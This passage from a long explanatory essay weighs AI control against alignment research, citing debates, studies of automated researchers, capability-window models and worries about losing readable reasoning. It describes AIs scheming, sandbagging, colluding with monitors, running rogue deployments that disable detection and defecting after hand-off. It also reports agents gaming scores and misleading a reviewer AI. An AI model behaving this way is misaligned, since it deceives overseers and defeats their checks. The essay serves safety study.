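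Shlegeris also argued that slop would be much harder to eliminate if the AIs were scheming. That seems right, since a schemer could pass off sabotage as an ordinary mistake. Wentworth answered that AIs probably wouldn't scheme enough, or competently enough, for this to be the main difficulty. He said that if slop and scheming both stayed at about their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the greater obstacle to using AI for alignment.

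Shlegeris thought Wentworth's position required him not to care whether huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming against people. Wentworth said he was relying on several other possibilities. The AIs that matter most might arrive before there are huge numbers of such geniuses. Simply reading the AIs' reasoning might still work well enough to deal with scheming. The AIs might not scheme by default, or their schemes might fail because they didn't fully cooperate with each other. The future might also be so strange that this whole picture was wrong. He thought these possibilities together were far more likely than the usual scheming story.

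The two also disagreed about how hard it is to catch false answers. Shlegeris expected fairly simple consistency checks to make it hard for an AI to keep up a deliberate lie. Wentworth replied that the typical false answer repeats a natural mistake, perhaps one that most human experts make, so an AI could give it consistently. Shlegeris thought researchers could probably solve most of this problem and was working on it. Wentworth said he was claiming only that the problem was harder than Shlegeris's example suggested.

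### The argument they didn't have

About eight months after publishing the essay, Wentworth returned to it because he thought some readers wrongly believed he owed Shlegeris an answer. In his view, Shlegeris had accepted the limitations of control and replied, in effect, that scheming still seemed important. Wentworth admitted that he hadn't argued strongly against that belief either. He expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and said Shlegeris expects the opposite. They had identified their disagreement but never debated it, and Wentworth was content to leave it there.

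To win that debate, Wentworth would have to show that companies are likely to deal with early schemers without much more research, and that work on slop can succeed. His list of possibilities begins to support the first claim, but he gave no probabilities, and some items could fail together. For example, a change that made an AI's reasoning unreadable would remove one protection and could make it easier for AIs to cooperate in secret.

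Shlegeris would have to show that early AIs are reasonably likely to scheme, that basic precautions wouldn't stop them, and that stopping them would noticeably improve what happens with superintelligence. The last claim is the hardest to support with experiments on current models, because it depends on what companies and governments would do after an AI escaped or committed sabotage.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), his colleague Ryan Greenblatt takes a position closer to Wentworth's on the danger from slop. He predicts that when AI research first becomes fully automated, the biggest safety problem will probably be capable AIs doing bad work that looks good. He calls this future "Slopolis". He says his concern is similar to Wentworth's, but he is more hopeful that some employees at AI companies will notice the problem and that there will be ways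 to reduce it.

Greenblatt still worries about schemers. He thinks the current design of AI systems makes scheming less likely, partly because models still reason in a form that people can read. But he expects models to start reasoning in a form that people can't read, or to gain a memory that people can't inspect, before AI research is fully automated, and he would then worry much more about scheming. At far higher levels of capability, he would be very worried even without these changes. If scheming becomes the main problem only at those levels, Redwood Research's safeguards may no longer work by then, which would support Wentworth's view of control. If it becomes the main problem when the design changes as Greenblatt expects, companies would face schemers while those safeguards could still stop them.

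## Can AI that is controlled but not trusted do alignment research?

Redwood Research's safeguards are meant only for early AI. Much of the value of control therefore depends on what people do with that AI while the safeguards still work. The usual proposal is to have it do alignment research, even though it might be a schemer, until people have built an AI they can trust. If this works, controlling early AI also reduces the danger from superintelligence. If it doesn't, a company's safeguards may stop working while alignment is still unsolved.

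### From controlled AI to trusted AI

Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Working out how to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of work, and human researchers may be too slow and too few to finish in time once AI speeds up AI development. In a talk on the subject, he called safely automating this research "basically the key question for solving alignment".

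Carlsmith suggests aiming first for an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks this is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence. People might still check such an AI's work as it appears and step in when they find a problem. In a hand-off, humans go further and let AI systems take over safety research and the decisions about it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes AIs that do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and decide on strategy.

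Together, these proposals give a plan with four steps:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| People use AIs that might be schemers for safety research | Safeguards that prevent a catastrophe, and a way to get good research out of the AIs |
| People use the results to build an AI they can trust | Tests that work even for tasks whose results are hard to check, and evidence that the new AI isn't scheming |
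| People hand off safety research and the decisions about it | An AI with good judgement as well as good intentions, which still accepts correction from humans |
| The trusted AI builds and aligns its successors | Enough time for alignment to keep up with capability while rivals advance |

People can hand off the work gradually. If they trust an AI with everything except strategy, they can keep making the strategic decisions until a later AI is good enough. Greenblatt would hand off to an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires, because a more capable one is more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Even an AI no cleverer than the top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast.

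The first trusted AI only has to be good enough to make its successors wiser and better aligned than itself. Greenblatt calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. If the hand-off starts well, he tentatively gives the AIs a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, given a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as a month. That estimate leaves out the difficulty of starting well, and the post mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming.

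An AI's good behaviour under control may reveal little about what it would do after a hand-off. A participant in a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagines an AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely, then defect once it is responsible for creating its successor. The participant thinks people might be able to detect this plan. If they can't, the AI could have a perfect record until people stop watching it.

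### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophical problems in AI safety, predicts that controlled but unaligned AIs probably won't be very useful for solving alignment. Commenting on *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, he says they could help with the parts that people can easily check, but people would have little reason to trust the AIs' work on parts that are philosophically confusing and hard to check. One such question might be how an AI should act for people whose wishes will change as they learn more, which no experiment could settle.

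Dai expects people to use these AIs to control more powerful ones instead. People would then be trying to restrain increasingly intelligent unaligned AIs, and the situation would become more and more fragile. The AIs might also persuade some people to trust alignment work that they shouldn't. Dai thinks anyone who follows this plan is betting that alignment has no philosophically confusing or hard-to-check parts, and he asks how they could know that.

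He has similar doubts about aligning weaker AIs with methods that won't work on stronger ones, then asking the weaker AIs to figure out how to align the stronger ones. But he thinks this would be a better plan than control, because researchers might learn something about the harder problem by working on the easier one.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two hard-to-check tasks that any such plan involves. One is judging how much one can infer about alignment from indirect evidence, such as honesty test results.

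The other task is combining many results into one estimate of the risk. Suppose three tests would each miss a schemer 10 percent of the time. A schemer would pass all three one time in a thousand if the tests fail independently, but one time in ten if they all share the same flaw. Someone who knew each test's exact error rate could therefore still be wrong about the combined error rate by a factor of a hundred. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to share more flaws than human research, because copies of one model have the same weights and training.

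A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* says that people can ultimately evaluate AI capabilities research by something as objective as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt replied to Dai that a lot of helpful alignment work doesn't depend on conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubted that evaluation was so hard. He also proposed an easier target than aligning superintelligence. The AIs would have to beat top human experts on speed and cost in every relevant field, including philosophy. They would also have to be aligned well enough for people to defer to them on questions such as how to handle the risks from later AI. Once people had handed over those decisions, the AIs might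 work on aligning smarter systems or choose a completely different approach.

He thinks it would be difficult but not impossible to reach this target with about 95 percent confidence by applying huge amounts of AI labour to fairly ordinary empirical methods. Researchers would test techniques on many models with known flaws, get a rough idea of what goes on inside AI systems, and check whether an AI does good work in conceptual fields where people know the answers. Even without reaching that level of confidence, he thinks this work could greatly reduce the risk, for example by a factor of four.

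These figures are Greenblatt's guesses. At 95 percent confidence, people would still have a one in 20 chance of handing decisions to an AI that didn't deserve their trust. Greenblatt calls this level "objectively unreasonable", though much better than doing nothing. The value of a fourfold reduction depends on the original risk, since it could mean a drop from 40 percent to 10 percent or from 4 percent to 1 percent.

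Mark Xu, whose post started the discussion, would leave philosophically confusing questions as much as possible to the "long reflection", a proposed period when humanity is safe and can take its time over them. He sees control as a way to help produce AIs that keep humanity's options open until then.

Carlsmith explains in more detail how experiments could help with questions that experiments can't settle. He sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. In the first, they have a number to improve, such as how often a model flatters its users. In the second, ordinary science, they have no single number but can run experiments and test predictions. In the third, which he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue. This kind includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, and humanity has a much weaker record of judging it.

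Alignment includes every kind of research, and Carlsmith worries most about the conceptual kind. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an expert-level AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances, just as they might build an AI physicist without doing a lot of physics themselves. They could first automate the experimental work, then use the automated research to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers find the ones they missed. They could also keep recent events out of an AI's training data and score its forecasts of those events.

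Dai's objection still applies to the choice of which AI to trust. People would have to decide whether an AI was good enough at philosophy to solve the philosophical problems for them, and they could test it only on questions whose answers they already accept. Greenblatt's approach depends on success with those questions predicting success with unsolved ones, which is doubtful if the unsolved ones have stayed open because they are a different kind of question.

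### What would the controlled AI achieve?

Greenblatt thinks controlled AI would be valuable even if it didn't speed up alignment research. People could study very powerful AIs directly, and making the case for a pause might be radically easier than it is today.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wants a concrete account of how any of this would happen. In the same discussion, he says the important and difficult part is working out how to use controlled AIs to achieve either a global moratorium or unprecedented progress on the hard parts of alignment. He thinks people could make progress on that question, but he rarely sees those who start thinking about control address it. He says they mostly come up with more commercial applications of AI.

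Another participant then asked Redwood's researchers how capable a useful AI would be, what it would do, how likely it was that people could control it by a given year, and what safeguards they would need. The researchers pointed to a general description of the AI's capabilities and uses, but they had nothing in writing about the likelihood of control or the safeguards. One of them called their answer about what the AI would do "ok but not amazing".

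Tyler Tracy offered a more modest answer under *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He thought safety researchers should have a controlled AI help with research their own teams had already planned, rather than just ask it to solve alignment and do what it says. Jake Mendel doubted that this would be enough if superintelligence arrived within ten years. He thought humans working alone would come nowhere near having methods to align it by then, so the crucial ideas would probably have to come from AIs.

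Greenblatt's 2026 post partly meets Habryka's demand by setting out what AIs would have to do after a hand-off and what people should look for beforehand. But Greenblatt warns that the post doesn't give a very clear picture of exactly what is needed, or enough examples.

### Schemers and careless researchers

Carlsmith describes an employer whose checks would catch accidental bugs in a program, but not bugs the programmer hid on purpose. The checks are good enough if the employer has reason to think the programmer is honest. When the programmer might be a scheming AI, the employer has no such reason and needs much better checks.

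Some ways of predicting an AI's performance also stop working if the AI is scheming. Suppose people can judge answers to easy and moderately hard physics problems, but not to very hard ones. They could train an AI on the easy problems and test it on the moderately hard ones to get some idea of how it would do on the very hard ones. The result is useful evidence about an AI that is merely careless, but a schemer could answer well where people can check and badly where they can't.

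A schemer could also hold back, and people who saw that its research was mediocre might not realize it could have done better. Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research despite this danger: AIs might turn out not to scheme, people might detect or prevent scheming, or people might get expert-level work even from schemers. He finds the third option quite scary and thinks it probably requires very good methods for judging the research itself.

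Buck Shlegeris counts getting useful research from schemers as part of control, but not getting it from AIs that aren't scheming, which he thinks calls for somewhat different techniques. In early 2025 he said Redwood had mostly studied how to stop schemers from causing sudden, concentrated catastrophes, because that was simpler, and hoped to do more on getting useful research. A company could make its AI harmless and still get nothing of value from it.

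One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought scheming AIs would be more likely to deliberately underperform in safety research than in capabilities research. Another disagreed, replying that a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to those AIs as to humans, unless they could make it share their aims or bargain with it. Whatever the AIs preferred, they might find it harder to underperform unnoticed in capabilities research, where success is easier to measure.

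Alignment has a clear advantage here, because an aligned AI would give its best effort at alignment research without being forced or persuaded, although it could still make honest mistakes. People might have to bargain with a misaligned AI. Some supporters of control suggest finding out what such an AI wants and offering it something in return, such as storing its weights so that people can compensate it later. Control would make the agreement easier to enforce and weaken the AI's bargaining position.

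The AI would need some reason to believe the offer, and Tracy thinks people need to do more work on making such promises credible. They would also need to be able to tell a real advance in alignment from a failure that looks like one. Otherwise they wouldn't know whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain and should get what they promised.

### Research with a score to improve

Two studies from 2026 give some idea of what AI systems can do as researchers when nobody has made them scheme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in other models. These included deception, caving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training.

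For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research and each other's results, then proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tests. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and the rules forbade them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

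share of the gap closed = (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

A model that went from 40 to 70 percent would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

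For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on an extra test hidden from them. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in simulated conversations where another AI tried to bring out the bad behaviour. But the agents didn't eliminate the failures. When Chen and colleagues compared versions of their system on the tendency to give in to users, the full version closed only 23 percent of the gap in one comparison and 29 percent in another.

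Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. For all seven failures that people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction.

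A smaller experiment came closer to the plan of using one AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The agents cheated in at least 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But these are only the cases an AI monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

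In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. That problem resembles the one people will face when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. In both studies, though, the agents had a score to improve, and Dai had already accepted that AIs could help with work that people can easily check.

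### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions that no automatic test could settle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the main study by Chen and colleagues. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

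They clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

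AI reviewers warned the agents about many of the faults that the authors later found, and one that saw only the finished drafts never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the research. This might mean that AI can already help people judge research that it can't yet do well. But since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

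They found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them, so their failures look like poor judgement rather than sabotage. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

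Carlsmith hopes to automate experimental research first and then use it to improve conceptual research. This result is a problem for that plan because both questions called for experiments. In mid-2026, agents could improve a score that people had chosen for them, but they couldn't yet run a good experimental project on their own.

On the other hand, the bad work didn't fool anyone. But the graders had spent months answering the same questions, so they were unusually well placed to judge it. People who ask an AI how to align superintelligence won't already have an answer to compare with the AI's.

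Neither study used an AI that was trying to sabotage its research, so neither shows whether people could get good work from a schemer. They also didn't cover the philosophical questions that worry Dai or test whether any AI was fit for a hand-off. For a more direct test of the plan, researchers could train an AI to hold back or sabotage its work, then give it an open-ended alignment question that one group of people had already answered in secret. A second group, who didn't know the answer, would try to get it from the AI.

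## How far does each approach hold as AI grows more capable?

Controlled AI can do alignment research only while it is capable enough to help and the safeguards still work. The control window is the range of AI capability in which control research prevents a takeover that would otherwise succeed. AI below this range is too weak to take over even without control research, while AI above it can take over despite that research.

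Someone questioning supporters of control suspected that an AI people can control might be too weak to get humanity out of danger, and that one strong enough to do so might also be able to defeat the tests of its safeguards. The supporters replied that they had in mind AI that can do nearly all key research tasks by itself. Redwood Research expects that, over a significant range of capability, AI will be very useful and very dangerous, but safeguards could still greatly reduce the risk from scheming. Beyond that range, adequate safeguards would make the AI too inefficient to be worth using, and eventually people couldn't reliably test whether the safeguards worked.

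Alec Harris, who writes about AI safety, accepts that there is a control window but expects it to be narrow and to close early. He thinks alignment work will remain useful at higher levels of AI capability than control work will, which is his main reason for wanting the field to do about eight times as much alignment work as control work.

### Adding up the work done inside the window

Harris explains his view with a made-up scale of "intelligence points". An AI needs 200 points to take over without control research and 225 with basic safeguards, so there is a 25-point window in which the safeguards prevent a takeover.

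He thinks 200 points is already a high level of ability. To take over, an AI would have to escape from its developers, gain power, overcome human resistance and solve many problems that nobody had trained it to solve. Safeguards therefore have to work against a very capable AI from the start of the window, and each improvement has to work against an even more capable one.

If the purpose of control is to get alignment research out of AI, the value of the window is the total amount of useful research done inside it:

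research done in the window = ∫ r(t) dt

Here r(t) is the rate of useful alignment research at time t, and the integral runs from the moment AI reaches 200 points to the moment it reaches 225. A wider window is better, and so is one at higher capability, because more capable AI can do more research.

The speed of AI progress matters as much as the width. The safeguards add five months if AI gains 5 points a month, but only one month if it gains 25.

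Suppose that AI produces 10 units of alignment research a month at 200 points, and that its output rises steadily to 20 units a month at 225 points and 30 at 250. The total then depends on the window's position and on the speed of progress:

| Control window | Research at 5 points a month | Research at 25 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 225 points | 75 units | 15 units |
| 225 to 250 points | 125 units | 25 units |

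These totals assume that faster AI progress doesn't also speed up alignment research. But it might, if AI is progressing faster because AI systems are doing more of the research. If alignment research also became five times as fast, it would produce the same 75 units in the one-month window from 200 to 225 points as in the five-month one. The important question would then be whether alignment research keeps pace with capabilities research. Other work wouldn't speed up so easily, because people would still have only a month to read the results, decide which AI to trust and agree on new rules with other companies or governments.

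The 25 points are the benefit of having basic safeguards at all. Someone choosing their next project needs to know how much further that project would extend the window. If another year of control research would raise the upper end from 225 to 230 points, the window would last one month longer at the slower speed and about six days longer at the faster one.

### The alignment window

Harris applies the same analysis to alignment. The alignment window is the range of capability in which alignment research prevents a takeover that would otherwise succeed. He counts any degree of alignment that rules out a takeover as sufficient, even if the AI isn't perfectly aligned.

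He thinks people often judge alignment by a stricter standard than control. Alignment research began when fewer people expected early AI to help align later AI, so people often asked whether a method would work on superintelligence. Control researchers usually ask only whether their safeguards would hold long enough for AI to do useful work. By that standard, an alignment method that fails on superintelligence could still be very valuable. One reader who had favoured control admitted to applying this double standard.

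The two windows also affect each other. In a simple model, an AI takes over at the first level of capability where it is both misaligned and able to win. That level is the higher of two thresholds: the point where AI becomes misaligned, and the point where it can defeat the safeguards. Suppose that control research moves the second threshold from 200 to 225 points, and that alignment research moves the first one up by 40 points. The result depends on when AI would have become misaligned without that research:

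| AI would become misaligned at | Takeover with neither | Takeover with control research | Takeover with alignment research | Takeover with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 points | 200 | 225 | 200 | 225 |
| 190 points | 200 | 225 | 230 | 230 |
| 240 points | 240 | 240 | 280 | 280 |

If AI becomes misaligned early, alignment research has to achieve a lot before it delays a takeover at all, while control research helps immediately. If AI stays aligned until 240 points, control research adds nothing, because the AI becomes misaligned only after the safeguards can no longer stop it. Harris's view is closest to this last case, since he thinks AI will probably still be aligned throughout the control window.

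Anyone who doesn't know which case is right has a reason to do both kinds of work. If the three cases are equally likely, control research delays a takeover by about 17 points on average and alignment research by about 23. If alignment research moves its threshold by only 20 points, its average benefit falls to 10, less than that of control research. Which kind of research helps more therefore depends on both how much progress alignment researchers can make and how soon safeguards fail.

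### Why alignment might hold further

Harris's main argument is that control researchers face an AI that is looking for ways to make their safeguards fail, and that it becomes a better opponent as it grows more capable. Alignment researchers instead have to solve problems with data and training algorithms. More capable AI may require better data or new algorithms, but Harris expects this difficulty to grow more slowly than the AI's abilities.

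He adds that most people in AI safety think aligning a superintelligence, though extremely hard, is more feasible than controlling one. He thinks they should therefore also expect alignment methods to last longer than control methods at lower levels of capability. This doesn't quite follow, because today's alignment methods might fail before today's safeguards do, even if people eventually align superintelligence with a method that nobody has invented yet.

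Harris also argues that current AI starts from a favourable place. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to imitate examples of good answers. A model trained this way mostly simulates the kinds of characters that appear in its training data, and has little tendency to pursue power for itself. Harris thinks this start is fairly forgiving, and that erasing it completely would take a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results.

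His own earlier work suggests how that could happen. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI models likely to develop power-seeking behavior with advanced training*, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on long tasks. He expects this to make models choose actions for their consequences, which gives them reasons to seek power. It would be hard to stop other developers from building such AI unless the leading companies acted in advance. If he is right, the training that makes AI useful for long research projects may also end the alignment window.

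Some people hope to extend the window one generation at a time. An aligned AI could help align its successor, which would be less capable than its helper for most of its training. People could therefore instil good values early and try to preserve them as the successor improved. One supporter thinks Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is already a sound starting point.

Even if the starting point is sound, every later step has to work. If ten steps each have an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 60 percent. The steps might not be independent, since a good step could produce a better helper for the next one, and a hidden mistake could spread through all the later generations.

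*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* cautions against reading too much into the good behaviour of current models. It uses AI researcher Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be, which includes problems as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Alignment is at the easy end of the scale if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. But the essay argues that there is little evidence so far against alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

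Alignment could become that difficult partly because of what Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "generalization without room for mistakes". AI has to reject catastrophically dangerous actions when it really has the chance to take them. Developers can't safely test this by giving it a real chance to take over, so they have to rely on how it behaves in lower-stakes situations. As AI becomes more capable, its real opportunities may differ more and more from those situations. Alignment researchers may therefore face a problem that grows with capability even if they have no intelligent opponent.

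### Training as an opponent

Harris considers the objection that alignment researchers do have an opponent in the training process. Training changes a model in whatever way improves its score, so it can teach the model to exploit its reviewers' mistakes, as with slop. More training then makes the problem worse. Harris thinks the comparison between training and a hostile AI is overstated.

One reader used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion about which approach fails first. The reader pointed out that developers train a model directly for the qualities they associate with alignment, so training can exploit any flaw in how they measure them. When developers use tools to look inside a model, they can choose not to train it against those tools. Training then doesn't directly push the model to defeat the tools, though the model itself might still do so. The reader expects capable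 models to defeat them eventually, but considers a model easier to defend against than the training process. Control could therefore keep working long after alignment methods had failed, if alignment doesn't come easily.

This argument helps control only if developers leave their monitoring tools out of training. A company that used such a tool to find a problem might be tempted to train the model until the warning disappeared, and would then not know whether it had removed the problem or only the warning. The argument also applies best to tools that examine a model's inner workings. It is of little use in judging whether other safeguards would stop a model much cleverer than its overseers.

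### Whether the control window opens earlier

In the table of takeover levels, an AI that becomes misaligned at 150 points does no harm until it reaches 200. Several of Harris's critics think this assumption is the main mistake in his account of control. An AI too weak to take over could still sabotage safety research or start a rogue deployment, the dangers Tyler Tracy raised in reply to Wentworth. By preventing such harm, control could make later AI better aligned and leave it with fewer ways to escape.

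If the useful range for control begins at 150 points, it is 75 points wide. AI would pass through it in 15 months at 5 points a month, or in three months at 25. The extra time from slower progress also comes before the most capable AI arrives, when safeguards only have to contain less capable systems.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has described how a rogue deployment might eventually lead to a takeover. Copies of an AI would first run secretly inside an AI company and compromise the systems meant to find them. The company, unaware, would keep supplying computing power and building more capable models, which would help hide and expand the deployment. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the rogue copies could gain control of the company, and governments and armed forces might depend on its systems by then. In August 2026, Cotra expected AI agents to be capable of starting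 such a deployment within about six months, though she didn't predict a takeover in that time.

If this account is right, the AI that starts the process doesn't need to be able to finish it. A safeguard that stops the first step could prevent a takeover by a much stronger AI that the safeguard could never have contained. The benefit of early control would then last well beyond the point where the safeguards stopped working.

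In an exchange with Harris, another critic made a similar case, arguing that a rogue deployment would give AI time to develop more coherent aims, make long plans and find more ways to sabotage its successors. Harris asked why preventing a rogue deployment should be easier than preventing other catastrophes, since the AIs could still cooperate in secret or defeat weaker monitors. The critic answered that it wasn't especially easy, but that control was powerful for general reasons, since people could deny AI a place to think in secret and could block or examine suspicious actions.

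Another commenter would apply control even earlier, to AI that isn't scheming at all. In the commenter's example, a model cheats on 10 percent of difficult tasks that people can't easily check, including alignment experiments. The commenter guessed that control methods might reduce this to 2 percent. That would make AI more useful for alignment research long before it could take over. It would also weaken Harris's case for preferring alignment work so strongly, because the benefit would come from adding control to an AI that is already mostly aligned.

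These replies lengthen the window, but they also change the purpose of control. Preventing a takeover at 225 points, stopping secret sabotage at 150 points and catching ordinary cheating may require different methods. Success at catching ordinary cheating is therefore only modest evidence that safeguards will work against schemers.

Harris also thinks catching an AI scheming would be good on the whole, even if the AI produced no useful research, since researchers could study it and the discovery might serve as a warning shot. But he doubts that control research would lead to many discoveries that people wouldn't have made anyway, because he expects the window to be so short.

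### Whether better AI makes better overseers

Control could keep up with AI if people used more capable AI to watch other AI. But an overseer that people can't trust might secretly cooperate with the AI it is watching, and then its greater ability wouldn't help them. Harris sees no reason to expect methods for preventing this collusion to improve as quickly as AI does.

People could avoid this problem by using only overseers they trust, but they could no longer trust a more capable overseer on the grounds that it was too weak to scheme. They would need another way to know that it deserved their trust. Control of more capable AI may therefore depend on success in alignment. If alignment succeeded, a trusted AI at 220 points might let people control an untrusted one at 230, which they could never do with an overseer at 150. Work on telling aligned models from schemers could extend both windows.

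Limiting an AI's permissions might hold up better than monitoring. If people decide in advance what an AI needs for a task and withhold everything else, they don't have to judge each of its actions correctly. Harris finds this argument partly convincing but thinks the advantage is limited. Tighter permissions can also make an AI less useful, and an AI doing open-ended research needs more freedom than one doing a narrow task.

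AI might also invent better ways to control AI. Harris thinks this changes the comparison only if AI is better at finding new ideas for control than for alignment. He puts the probability of that at about 55 percent. Because this is close to even, it barely affects his view, especially while people still come up with most of the ideas.

### Early and late accounts of the danger

In April 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and Redwood Research held a 200-person conference on control. FAR.AI's report, *ControlConf 2026* (2026), describes two accounts of when control would most clearly reduce the risk from a scheming AI.

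In the early account, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but an AI that is better than any human programmer uses its position inside a company to hack the company's data centre or sabotage the alignment of its successor. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, argued at the conference that early models can't take over the world directly, but the data centres they run on give them a great deal of leverage.

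In the late account, the decisive moment comes at or just before superintelligence. A company discovers that its new AI seeks power, and the outcome depends on whether anyone can contain it.

Several speakers used the same timeline, taken from a model that Larsen helped to build:

| Stage | Assumed date |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Early 2029 |
| Superintelligence | Mid-2029 |

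These dates are a 25th-percentile estimate, so the model gives only about a one in four chance of progress this fast. On this timeline, about a year would separate the first automated coder from superintelligence. Control researchers would be protecting most of that year under the early account, but only the end of it under the late account.

The early account makes a stronger case for control research, because it concerns AI that people may still be able to restrain. The late account may involve more danger, but it depends on safeguards working close to the capability level where Redwood Research expects them to fail. Safeguards that worked only briefly could still be valuable if people used the time to shut the AI down. If people kept running it and making it more capable, the safeguards would probably only delay the disaster.

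Both accounts assume a schemer whose copies all cooperate to gain power over a long period. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research instead described "fitness seekers", AIs that mostly care about scoring well on their current task and are often easy to satisfy. They might do sloppy work, develop different motives while in use or fall under someone else's influence, and they would attempt a takeover only once they were capable enough. If most early AIs are like this, the early danger will come mainly from bad work and changing motives, and safeguards against a coordinated plot will become important later.

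Speakers at the conference largely agreed that most of the danger still lay in the future. This makes it hard to choose projects, because a method that works well on current AI may depend on a property that later AI won't have.

### If AI stops reasoning in readable text

Readable reasoning is one such thing. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AIs can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. In 2024, Redwood Research said one reason a red team could hope to match early AI at finding attacks was that language models could do only a little step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. If people monitored what a model wrote, it would have to plan against them within that limit.

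If AI could reason at length without leaving readable text, it would lose much of this disadvantage. The same safeguards might then hold only up to 210 points on Harris's scale, instead of 225. Redwood Research thought people could still limit how much private reasoning AI did and how much unreadable memory different copies shared.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* recounts a mid-2025 paper in which researchers, including several at OpenAI, argued that readable reasoning was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. At the 2026 conference, Aryan Bhatt warned that many current control techniques would become obsolete or need major changes if companies lost readable reasoning. He had the same worry about AI that keeps learning while people use it. Bowen Baker of OpenAI said his team was releasing tests of how well a given monitor can predict something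 about a model from its written reasoning. Such tests could warn people that control was becoming less workable, but they wouldn't prevent that.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. At about the same time, a change in the model's design started an argument over whether the whole industry would give up readable reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a standard reasoning model passes information through all its layers, writes out a step in words and feeds the words back in to produce the next step. In a "looped" design, a group of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. These repeated passes are part of the reasoning, but they leave no text for people to read.

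Companies have strong reasons to use such designs. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. A company that keeps all its models' reasoning readable might therefore pay more to run them and reveal more to its rivals.

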